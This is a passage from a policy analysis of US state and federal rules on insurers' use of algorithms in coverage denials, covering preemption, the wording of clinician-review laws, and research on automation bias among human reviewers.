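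A rough estimate is that these two limits affect between 112 and 137 million people, or roughly a third to two-fifths of the US population. The inspector general's audit figures imply that Medicare Advantage has about 34 million enrollees. If 155 million people under 65 have coverage through an employer, and between half and two-thirds of them are in self-funded plans, those plans cover another 78 to 103 million.

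The estimate is partly too high, because ERISA does not shield the self-funded plans of state and local governments from state law. Washington's act, for example, covers the state's public employees. The estimate is also partly too low, because a state may leave out people it could have covered. Washington has not yet extended its new protections to Medicaid managed care, although the legislature declared that low-income residents "deserve the same patient protections" and promised to include them "as soon as feasible."

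### Oliva's proposal to regulate the product

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that states should reach more of these patients by regulating the software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. Her article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, is due to appear in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027. Monahan (2026) reviews it and describes the proposal in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

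Oliva's model statute, the Algorithm Validation Act, borrows from federal regulation of high-risk medical devices. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it, and the state would keep monitoring it afterward. The vendor would also have to disclose enough information for patients to use in an appeal, and people could sue over violations. New state offices staffed by data scientists, biostatisticians and civil rights lawyers would run the system, because Oliva thinks insurance commissioners are poorly suited to evaluating complex AI.

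The legal argument is that ERISA has never displaced ordinary product regulation just because a health plan buys the product. States already regulate pharmacies that serve self-funded plans, as well as some of the plans' vendors. Since 2016, many states have required pharmacy benefit managers to report how they set prices, according to *Data Transparency, ERISA Preemption, and Freedom of Contract*.

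Supreme Court decisions partly support the idea but also show where it is vulnerable. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Court upheld an Arkansas law on what pharmacy benefit managers must pay pharmacies, even though the law could raise costs for employer plans. But in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), it held that Vermont could not require a self-funded plan or its outside administrator to report claims data, because reporting is central to running a plan. Deciding claims is at least as central to running a plan. A state that kept an algorithm off the market would be controlling how plans decide claims, and a court might see little difference between regulating the tool and regulating the review. The disclosure duty and the right to sue look even weaker, since ERISA has its own rules on appeals and remedies.

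Oliva acknowledges that courts could rule against her. Monahan reports Oliva's fallback argument that the law would still apply to state and local government plans, church plans, Medicaid managed care, insured employer plans and Medicare Advantage, leaving a gap only for self-funded plans. Including Medicare Advantage seems too optimistic, because it has a separate preemption clause and a ruling on ERISA would not settle whether that clause blocks the law. Oliva wrote in 2025 that "states generally can't regulate Medicare." To reach Medicare Advantage plans, she would have to persuade a court that a law regulating vendors does not regulate the plans that use their software.

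Putting the duties on vendors is also difficult in practice because some insurers, like Cigna, build their own tools. The statute would have to treat such an insurer as a vendor, which makes the law look more like regulation of plans. Validation before sale can also miss harm that comes from how a tool is used. A tool like nH Predict could pass every test and still lead to wrongful denials through the timing of reviews, and only the later monitoring could detect that.

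Even so, the proposal would improve on current law for people in state-regulated plans, because most state laws do not require independent testing of a tool before an insurer uses it. For people in self-funded plans, whom Oliva most wants to help, a state would have to pass the law and defend it in court before anyone knew whether it worked.

### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

While states were adding these laws, the Trump administration was trying to limit state regulation of AI in general. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept those burdensome laws. In January 2026 the attorney general created a task force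 for the lawsuits. Her memo repeats the order's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes."

The order cannot repeal a state law. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to displace state law generally comes from Congress, which had twice considered barring state AI regulation and declined. She thought a challenge to the order would probably succeed. The privacy group EPIC made a similar argument in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

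In its 2026 legislative framework, the administration also recommended that Congress set a national standard that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. KFF points out that the framework has no recommendations specific to health care, so it is unclear whether the standard would override a utilization review law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets laws on AI development, so a rule on how insurers use a finished tool might survive. A broader Senate draft in September would let the federal government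 block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress has passed neither draft. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

The administration has yet to win a court ruling against a state AI law. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's general AI act, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. The government's case concerned discrimination. For example, it objected to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce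 the act against xAI while the court considered an injunction, and the legislature then amended the act. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had not published its list of burdensome laws, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found.

In August the Justice Department again backed xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the ban, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the ruling gives little indication of how other state laws would fare.

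Neither case involved a law written for utilization review, though the National Health Law Program notes that Colorado's original general act also covered it. Insurance laws may have some extra protection, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute does not override state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could remove that protection by naming insurance in a preemption bill. Arizona's wording might also help, since a rule that a clinician must review each denial is hard to describe as an AI law.

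Insurers want one national standard. AHIP, their main trade group, told KFF Health News that they need a "consistent, national approach," and an executive at another trade group argued that dealing with conflicting rules takes time away from patients. The complaint has some basis, since RISE finds that the state laws share the same main principles but differ in their disclosure formats, audits and reporting schedules. Only Congress can protect people in self-funded plans and Medicare Advantage, which is a better argument for a federal law, though insurers have less reason to make it.

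Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has offered nothing to replace them. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, told KFF Health News, "The question is, should it be state or not at all?" State regulation has support in both parties. Washington's act passed the Senate 49 to 0 and the House 94 to 0, and the Texas act passed 30 to 0 and 116 to 13. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed limits on AI in insurance claims, while California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on insurers' algorithms but vetoed a broader bill.

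Congress could address much of the insurers' complaint without overriding state laws. The Affordable Care Act set a federal minimum for appeals in private insurance, and states can go beyond it for the plans they regulate. A similar minimum for automated review, with a common reporting format, would protect people in self-funded plans for the first time. Insurers would still face some differences between states. But preempting state laws before a federal rule exists would reduce protection for patients in state-regulated plans and add none for those in self-funded plans.

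## Writing the requirement that a clinician make the denial

After deciding which denials a rule covers, a drafter has to decide who may make them and what that person must do first. State legislatures have borrowed heavily from the federal rules for Medicare Advantage, and RISE says CMS wrote the template for the 2026 laws.

### What the Medicare Advantage rules require

CMS issued the current rules in April 2023, and they have applied since January 2024. They cover the grounds for a denial and the person who reviews it.

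*Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires a plan to base medical-necessity decisions on factors that include Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's "medical history (for example, diagnoses, conditions, functional status), physician recommendations, and clinical notes." A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the evidence behind them.

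The rule on reviewers applies when a plan expects to deny all or part of a request as medically unnecessary. According to the Federal Register (2023), the decision "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current license from any state and expertise "appropriate for the services at issue," so an internist who knows rehabilitation could review a surgeon's request for nursing-facility care. The previous version, which FindLaw still reproduces, required only "sufficient medical and other expertise." The word "reviewed" in the current rule could allow software to draft the denial before the clinician checks it.

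The 2023 rules also involve physicians before any request arrives. A plan that uses prior authorization or similar controls must have a committee that reviews its policies on them at least once a year. Most of the members must be practicing physicians, and at least one of those physicians must be independent of the insurer. If a plan uses a software forecast to schedule reviews, that practice is arguably a policy the committee must approve, which would give physicians a say over the review dates.

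None of these provisions mentions algorithms. CMS addressed algorithms in a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). The memo lets plans use software to assist with coverage decisions, but a plan breaks the rules if its algorithm determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's history, doctor's recommendation or clinical notes. The memo also forbids plans to use AI to change their published criteria over time, as might happen if a model kept learning from new cases.

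Under the memo, a prediction of length of stay "alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending post-acute care. The plan can stop coverage only if the patient no longer needs that level of care on the day coverage ends, and it must establish this by "re-assessing the individual patient's condition" before it sends the notice. If the patient appeals, the plan bears the burden of proof.

A forecast estimates how long patients like the woman with the broken hip usually stay, but the plan has to find out whether she still needs daily nursing or therapy. However, the memo does not define a reassessment, so a plan might argue that rereading her chart is enough.

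The memo is also easier to undo than the rules it interprets, because CMS could withdraw it without the public comment that a rule change normally requires. In November 2024 the agency proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably, "whether from humans or automated systems." According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, CMS left the proposal out of the final rule in April 2025 but said it might return to the subject.

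### What the states enacted

The table compares twelve state laws. The California, Arizona and Colorado entries follow the enacted wording in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) and in the acts of the Arizona Legislature and the Colorado General Assembly. The Maryland, Nebraska and Texas entries follow the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Alabama's entry comes from *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), Illinois's comes from RISE, and the other four come from National Law Review. A dash means the source describes no such requirement. RISE also lists an earlier law in Connecticut.

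| State and bill | Effective date | Who may deny | What the decision must consider | Sole-basis ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A licensed physician or professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Stricter: software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Signed May 20, 2025 | — | The patient's own history and circumstances | No, but software may not replace providers' judgment |
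| Nebraska, LB 77 | Enacted 2025 | — | — | Yes |
| Texas, SB 815 | Enacted 2025 | — | — | Stricter: software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | The treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Yes |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | The insurer's medical director, using independent judgment | — | Yes, for "any other source" |
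| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | — | Yes |
| Alabama, SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | — | The patient's history and circumstances | — |
| Colorado, HB26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | A competent licensed professional must review and approve | Software: the patient's history and circumstances. Reviewer: the plan's terms | Yes |
| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | — | Yes |
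| Utah, SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | A person using independent medical judgment | — | Yes, for "any other source" |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person must review each downcoding | The medical association's billing guidelines | Applies only to downcoding |

A drafter copying one of these laws should start from the enacted text, because summaries often differ from it. California's act provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Kansas's researchers describe the act as banning software only as the "sole means" of denying care, but it has no such qualifier, and the word "solely" appears only in a separate clause on group data. An insurer that relied on the summary might let software issue denials as long as an employee played some part in them.

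National Law Review reports that Georgia requires a clinical peer, generally a clinician with a background like the treating doctor's, to participate in the review, while Silverboard and colleagues report that a licensed provider must approve the denial. The difference could decide a case, since someone can participate in a review without having the final say. Even an official summary can mislead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) puts the patient's clinical history and the clinician's review in a single item, as if the clinician had to read the history, but the act places that duty on the software.

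Arizona's law changed the most before enactment. An earlier version, in Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), provided that AI "may not be used to deny" a claim or request on medical grounds. The enacted provision on claims doesn't mention AI and instead sets out what the medical director must do. Insurers therefore can't avoid it by arguing that their software isn't AI, but they can still use AI for recommendations.

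### One denial under four wordings

The laws can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest only forbid basing a denial solely on software. Stronger laws require a clinician to approve the denial, or to reach the decision by independent judgment. The strongest require a clinician with relevant expertise to examine particular information about the patient.

In the case of the 60-year-old man with a state-regulated policy, the insurer approved ten days in a nursing facility instead of 20. On day nine his doctor asks for the other ten. The insurer's software forecasts that he can go home on day ten, summarizes his file and drafts a denial. One of the insurer's medical directors, a licensed physician trained in dermatology, reads the summary for a minute and approves the draft. She never opens the therapy notes, which record that he still cannot stand without help.

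**Software may not be the sole basis.** Under a ban like Nebraska's, the denial probably stands. The insurer can call the physician's agreement a second basis, and the ban sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute. A clerk's agreement might also be enough, unless another law requires a clinician.

**A clinician must approve.** In Colorado, a clerk's approval would not be enough, because a denial may not rest "solely on the output of an artificial intelligence system" unless a licensed professional has reviewed and approved it. The man's best argument would be that the physician lacked the right training. The professional must be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues," and a dermatologist may know little about recovery from a hip fracture. He would have more trouble arguing that she should have read the therapy notes. The act requires the software to use his clinical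 history, but it requires the human reviewer to review only the denial and the plan's terms. The legislature's opening declaration warns about AI that can "materially influence" denials without meaningful oversight, but the ban itself does not restrict AI that only influences a denial.

**A clinician must use independent judgment.** In Arizona the medical director must review each denial individually and "exercise independent medical judgment," without relying "solely on recommendations from any other source." Utah's law is similar. A patient can argue that the physician merely adopted the software's recommendation, and she can answer that she read the facts in the summary, thought about them and agreed. Independence is a state of mind, so the patient would need indirect evidence, such as the fact that she spent only a minute on the case. Arizona's provision also doesn't specify which records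 she must read or what specialty she must have.

**A clinician with relevant expertise must examine the patient's information.** The denial is most open to challenge in California and Washington. California requires the clinician to be competent in the clinical issues and to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and his individual circumstances. Washington lists the same three things. This duty is easier to enforce than a duty to be independent, because the insurer's computer logs can show whether the physician opened the therapy notes. But California's act doesn't specify that she must read the original notes, and it requires a review of the history only "as applicable." So the insurer could claim that she reviewed the history by reading a summary of it.

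Another clause of California's statute may help the man more than any duty on the insurer's physician. Once care is under way, the insurer may not stop it until his treating doctor has been notified of the decision and has agreed to a care plan that suits his medical needs. If his doctor believes he cannot safely go home, neither the software's forecast nor the dermatologist's approval is enough to stop his care.

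Texas does not fit this order because its ban limits the software's role instead of describing the clinician's. If "partly" making a denial includes drafting one that a physician adopts, the man's denial is illegal, and would be even if the physician had read every page of his file and the recommendation had been correct. If "partly" does not include drafting, the ban does not prohibit his denial.

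One weakness of California's wording is that it does not expressly require the clinician to decide independently. An insurer could make its physicians open every file and then punish those who rejected the software's forecast, as patients suing UnitedHealth allege it does. A statute could combine California's duty with Arizona's by requiring a clinician with expertise in the treatment to read the doctor's request and the underlying notes, not only a summary, and then decide independently. It could also forbid the insurer to penalize clinicians for disagreeing with the software.

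### Group data and the individual patient

Many of the laws also restrict the information that software may use. California bars a tool from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset," and Colorado has a similar clause. Alabama requires insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets. These rules appear to prohibit a tool such as nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients.

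A law against basing determinations "solely" on group data probably doesn't rule out predictive models. A model applies what it learned from the group to facts about the person, so its output never depends on group data alone. Colorado's clause is even easier to satisfy because it covers only determinations made "without reference to the individual's data," so a model could comply by using a single fact about the patient.

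Suppose two men of the same age live alone and break the same bone. After ten days, one can walk. The other has an infected wound, which is recorded only in the nursing notes. A model that uses only age, diagnosis and living situation will predict the same discharge date for both. The prediction uses each man's own data but leaves out the infection, which determines whether the second man can leave.

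California and Colorado address this by also requiring the tool to base its determination, "as applicable," on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the requesting provider presents and other relevant information in the record. A model that ignored the nursing notes would arguably violate that requirement, although the insurer could dispute whether the notes were applicable. A system like PxDx, which uses no clinical history, would be harder to defend. California's rules cover reviews both before and after treatment, so the timing of PxDx's checks would not exempt it.

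CMS's memo offers a better model for the final decision because it ties coverage to the patient's current need for care. An insurer cannot comply just by adding more personal data to a forecast. A state could adopt the same test and require the reviewer to identify which coverage criterion the patient fails and which fact in the record shows it. In the man's case, the dermatologist would have had to find evidence that he no longer needed daily therapy, but the therapy notes showed that he still did.

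A rule about the data software uses is a poor substitute for a rule about who decides. Silverboard and colleagues find one principle behind the 2026 laws, that an insurer cannot deny care based on AI alone. Yet neither their description of Alabama's act nor RISE's includes a clinician requirement or a ban on denials based on AI alone. If those descriptions are complete, an Alabama insurer could let software deny a request as long as the software used the patient's own history.

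### Objections from insurers and replies from physicians

When the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, considered a model law in 2025, industry representatives called it premature, according to the American Medical Association. The objection has some merit, because nobody has measured whether automation raises the rate of wrongful denials. But insurers also maintain that clinicians already make every medical-necessity denial. If that is true, a law requiring only that a clinician make the denial would cost them almost nothing. Stronger wordings would cost them more, because they require clinicians to spend time on each file.

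Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. If a physician spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 683,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 340 physicians. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $137 million, or about $4 a year for each of the program's 34 million enrollees. At $300 per denial, in line with the former Cigna executives' estimate, the total would be $1.2 billion, or $36 per enrollee. A new law would add less than this, because the plans already employ reviewers. The figures are also somewhat too high because some of the denials were presumably administrative.

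For expensive care such as a nursing-facility stay, either amount is small compared with the bill. The objection is stronger for cheap services, which an insurer would often pay for without review. Patients like Nick van Terheyden would benefit, but the insurer would also pay for some unnecessary tests, which premiums would have to cover. Physicians also have a stake in this, because they earn money from many of the disputed services.

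Insurers can also object that clinician review takes time. Most requests can avoid that delay, because insurers approve most of them and most of the laws still let software grant those approvals. A patient whose request goes to a clinician may wait longer for a decision, but if software had denied it immediately, she would have had to wait for an appeal.

California's wording unnecessarily strengthens the delay objection. Under the act, only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity." Read literally, that includes approvals, so software could not approve even a routine scan on medical grounds. The better reading is probably narrower, because the sentence refers back to a clause that covers only decisions to deny or modify a request. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by writing "denial" instead of "determination."

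These laws partly duplicate existing ones. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1120, the state already allowed only licensed physicians and other competent professionals to deny or modify care for medical reasons. But the older clause begins "No individual, other than," and an insurer could have argued that software is not an individual. The new act closes that gap, adds delays to the list of decisions that software may not make, and specifies what the clinician must consider. A law that only bans using software as the sole basis for a denial adds much less in a state that already requires a clinician to sign. Cigna's doctors signed the PxDx denials, so the company could have claimed to satisfy such a ban.

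Physicians' groups base their case for the requirement on what a doctor can notice. *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025), from the Arizona Medical Association, which helped to bring about HB 2175, argues that reviews belong with physicians who can make "nuanced clinical judgments" about each patient. Kansas's researchers also cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 61 percent of doctors were concerned that insurers' AI was increasing denials, but the survey does not show that AI caused an increase. The argument about clinical judgment is stronger, but it supports only the laws that make the physician look at the patient's information, because a doctor who just approves a summary cannot notice what it left out.

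Julie Willoughby, the Republican who sponsored the Arizona act, made a different argument in a statement reported by Fox News. She wanted denials to come from someone with "the training and ethical duty to put patients first." A licensed physician, unlike a program, can face professional discipline. Arizona's earlier House version included "unprofessional conduct" in the heading of its section on denials, which suggests that its sponsors meant to put reviewers' licenses at risk. The heading of the enacted section on claims omits the phrase. A legislature could reinforce the ethical duty by stating that a clinician who denies care without reading the required records commits unprofessional conduct. This might make it harder for insurers to recruit reviewers, but it would give reviewers a personal reason to read the records.

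## Checking whether the clinician's review changes the outcome

Requiring a clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician catches the software's mistakes, so regulators need a way to find out how often that happens. A physician can open every page that a statute requires, spend ten minutes on the file and still approve a denial she would not have issued on her own.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

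Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that human oversight requirements work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that make people responsible for overseeing government algorithms. He argues that people do this badly, often following wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. He also argues that the requirement legitimizes faulty tools. Because a person will check the output, an agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected, and nobody fixes it. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed off on its output.

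Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification before it could use the algorithm.

Cigna's PxDx fits his description well, because the doctors' signatures made a code check look like a medical decision. His remedy is less suited to this case, because he wrote about governments and the public doesn't vote on what a private insurer buys. A state insurance department could still require an insurer to provide the evidence before using a tool.

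Others have since reached similar conclusions. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, argued that lawmakers should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that case. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the Act to require tests of human oversight. The final Act tells providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal problems with that approach. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, and thinks the idea needs much closer scrutiny.

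Defenders of clinician review can fairly reply that a reviewer who catches a few mistakes is better than none. If a legislature dropped the requirement and changed nothing else, insurers could let software deny care unchecked. Oversight can also involve more than approving single decisions. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection paper, discusses using human judgment in a system's design and monitoring too. Green's argument is much weaker if professionals usually notice bad advice, so the remaining dispute is about how often they do.

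### What professionals do with wrong advice

In the experiment closest to a benefits decision, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles on 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply, so they did not decide who qualified. The researchers randomly assigned 31 to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They also varied the share of suggestions that were correct, from 53 to 100 percent.

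Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49 to about 70 percent on average. But wrong suggestions lowered it by 18 percentage points on the questions where the researchers tested them, from the 38 percent that caseworkers achieved alone. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy.

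Training does not solve the problem. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The gap was probably larger on the three flawed cases, since the average also includes three cases without planted errors. The result is discouraging for the EU's approach, because these physicians had been taught about AI's weaknesses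 and still followed it.

A third experiment recorded each doctor's own answer before showing them the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When their first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, they kept their own 65 percent of the time, so they were not simply deferring to the assistant.

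That figure excludes cases in which the physician and the assistant were both wrong from the start. The published counts imply that the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw its advice and in only 31 (34 percent) afterward.

In an experiment in Italy and Germany, hiring and lending professionals followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from one programmed for fairness (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

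Some medical trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI result in only 12 observations, or 0.2 percent. But that percentage counts every AI-assisted observation, including those in which the AI was right. An accurate tool gives doctors few chances to adopt a wrong result, so the figure is a poor measure of how well they resist bad advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable sign in physicians' notes that they had copied the chatbot's content. That trial has the advantage of taking place in real clinics, but its comparison of notes did not test how the physicians responded to errors.

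In the dermatology experiment, the assistant was right in about 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. A human check can therefore lower average accuracy. Clinician requirements can still be justified because most apply only to denials, and a wrongful denial does more harm than a needless approval. A legislature can reasonably accept several needless approvals to prevent one wrongful denial.

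None of these experiments tested insurers' medical directors. The directors may know the coverage criteria better than the participants knew their material, but they work for a company that saves money when they agree with a denial.

### How many wrong denials get through

A simple model shows how much depends on the reviewer:

wrongful denials that remain = N × e × (1 − d)

Let N be the number of denials the software recommends, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one. If N is 1,000 and e is 13 percent, 130 denials are wrong. The reviewer catches 26 of these and misses 104 if d is 0.2, but misses only 26 if d is 0.8.

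Both e and d are assumptions. The 13 percent used for e comes from the inspector general's 2022 report, which examined denials that insurers had already issued. If the insurers' reviewers caught some mistakes before the denials went out, the error rate among the original recommendations was higher. The two values of d are illustrative, and the 34 percent from the dermatology experiment falls between them.

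Reviewing 1,000 cases takes 20 minutes at PxDx's pace of 1.2 seconds a case, and about 167 hours at ten minutes a case. If the extra time raised d from 0.2 to 0.8, it would prevent 78 wrongful denials, each requiring a little over two hours of additional work. Assuming physicians are paid $200 an hour, that is about $430 per wrongful denial prevented. This is low compared with the $16,000 cost of a nursing-facility stay, but higher than the $350 bill for Nick van Terheyden's blood test. For cheap services, an insurer could do more good by paying without review or by lowering e, for example by removing a bad pair of codes from its list.

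The model also quantifies Green's worry about legitimacy. With d at 0.2, a reviewer prevents 26 of the 130 wrongful denials. But if the insurer, reassured by her signature, lets the software recommend 1,250 denials instead of 1,000, 130 wrongful denials remain, as many as if nobody had reviewed the original 1,000. With d at 0.8, the software would have to recommend 5,000 denials to cancel the benefit of her review. So Green's argument is strong when the reviewer catches few wrongful denials, but much weaker when she catches most of them.

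The formula leaves out the correct denials that a reviewer reverses. If she reversed a tenth of the 870 correct denials, the insurer would pay for 87 requests that did not meet its criteria. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally easy to catch, but a reviewer will notice some at once and may miss others even after reading the whole file.

### What helps a reviewer catch mistakes

Time matters, but in a less simple way than the calculation above assumes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI predictions. In 7 percent of the AI-aided assessments, an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made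 the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger. The size of an error matters when a reviewer decides how many days of care to approve. A hurried physician might cut a 20-day request to eight days when a less hurried one would have cut it to 15.

Workload determines how much time a reviewer has for each case. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If an insurer expects 30 decisions an hour, the reviewer has an average of two minutes per case, even if the statute requires reading the notes.

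People are also influenced by what they see first. In an experiment described in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity after seeing a suggested number (an anchor) and reading background information. On average, their estimates moved about half of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and about two-thirds of the way when they read the background first. An insurer could apply this finding by hiding the software's forecast until the reviewer has recorded her own decision.

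Hiding the forecast would not be enough by itself, because wrong advice still changed some of the dermatologists' and pathologists' answers even though they had all answered on their own first. Seeing the advice first is not always harmful either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. An insurer that hides the forecast should therefore also keep the reviewer's first answer and make her explain any change from approval to denial. This uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for expensive or urgent care.

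Access to the full record helps only if the reviewer can find information in it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though they should make it easier to check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians thought that no source supported the assistant's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, if a rule makes a reviewer name the fact in the record that justifies a denial, and the software supplies that fact, the rule may make her less likely to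 object. The rule should therefore require her to find the fact herself.

*AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

Relevant experience helps more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent correctly and very experienced readers 82.3 percent. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8 and 45.5 percent, so even the very experienced readers missed more than half. This is good evidence for requiring a reviewer who knows the treatment at issue, as California does, instead of any licensed physician.

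A reviewer may also see a mistake and have reasons not to act on it. An insurer can reward her for closing cases quickly or require a supervisor's consent before she departs from the recommendation. It can also punish her for departing from it, as patients allege UnitedHealth did. Little public evidence shows how insurers pay their reviewers or what targets they set, so a regulator would have to ask for the reviewers' contracts and performance reviews.

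The people who use a tool also differ in how much they learn about its failures. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, collected 31 US lawsuits and reported harms involving medical AI. When tools used by treating physicians performed poorly, hospitals and vendors mostly withdrew them after users complained. All 11 lawsuits over clinical decisions concerned tools used by others, mainly insurers and state agencies, and patients had to sue to challenge them. The collection includes only harms that became public, so it doesn't measure how common they are. Still, the difference makes sense because a treating doctor sees the patient again, while an insurer's reviewer may never learn that someone went home too early and fell. An insurer could provide some of this feedback by telling each reviewer which of her denials were reversed on appeal, and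 why.

### How an examiner can detect nominal review

A review is nominal if the clinician signs the denial without forming a judgment about the case. A state insurance examiner could look for nominal reviews in four ways.

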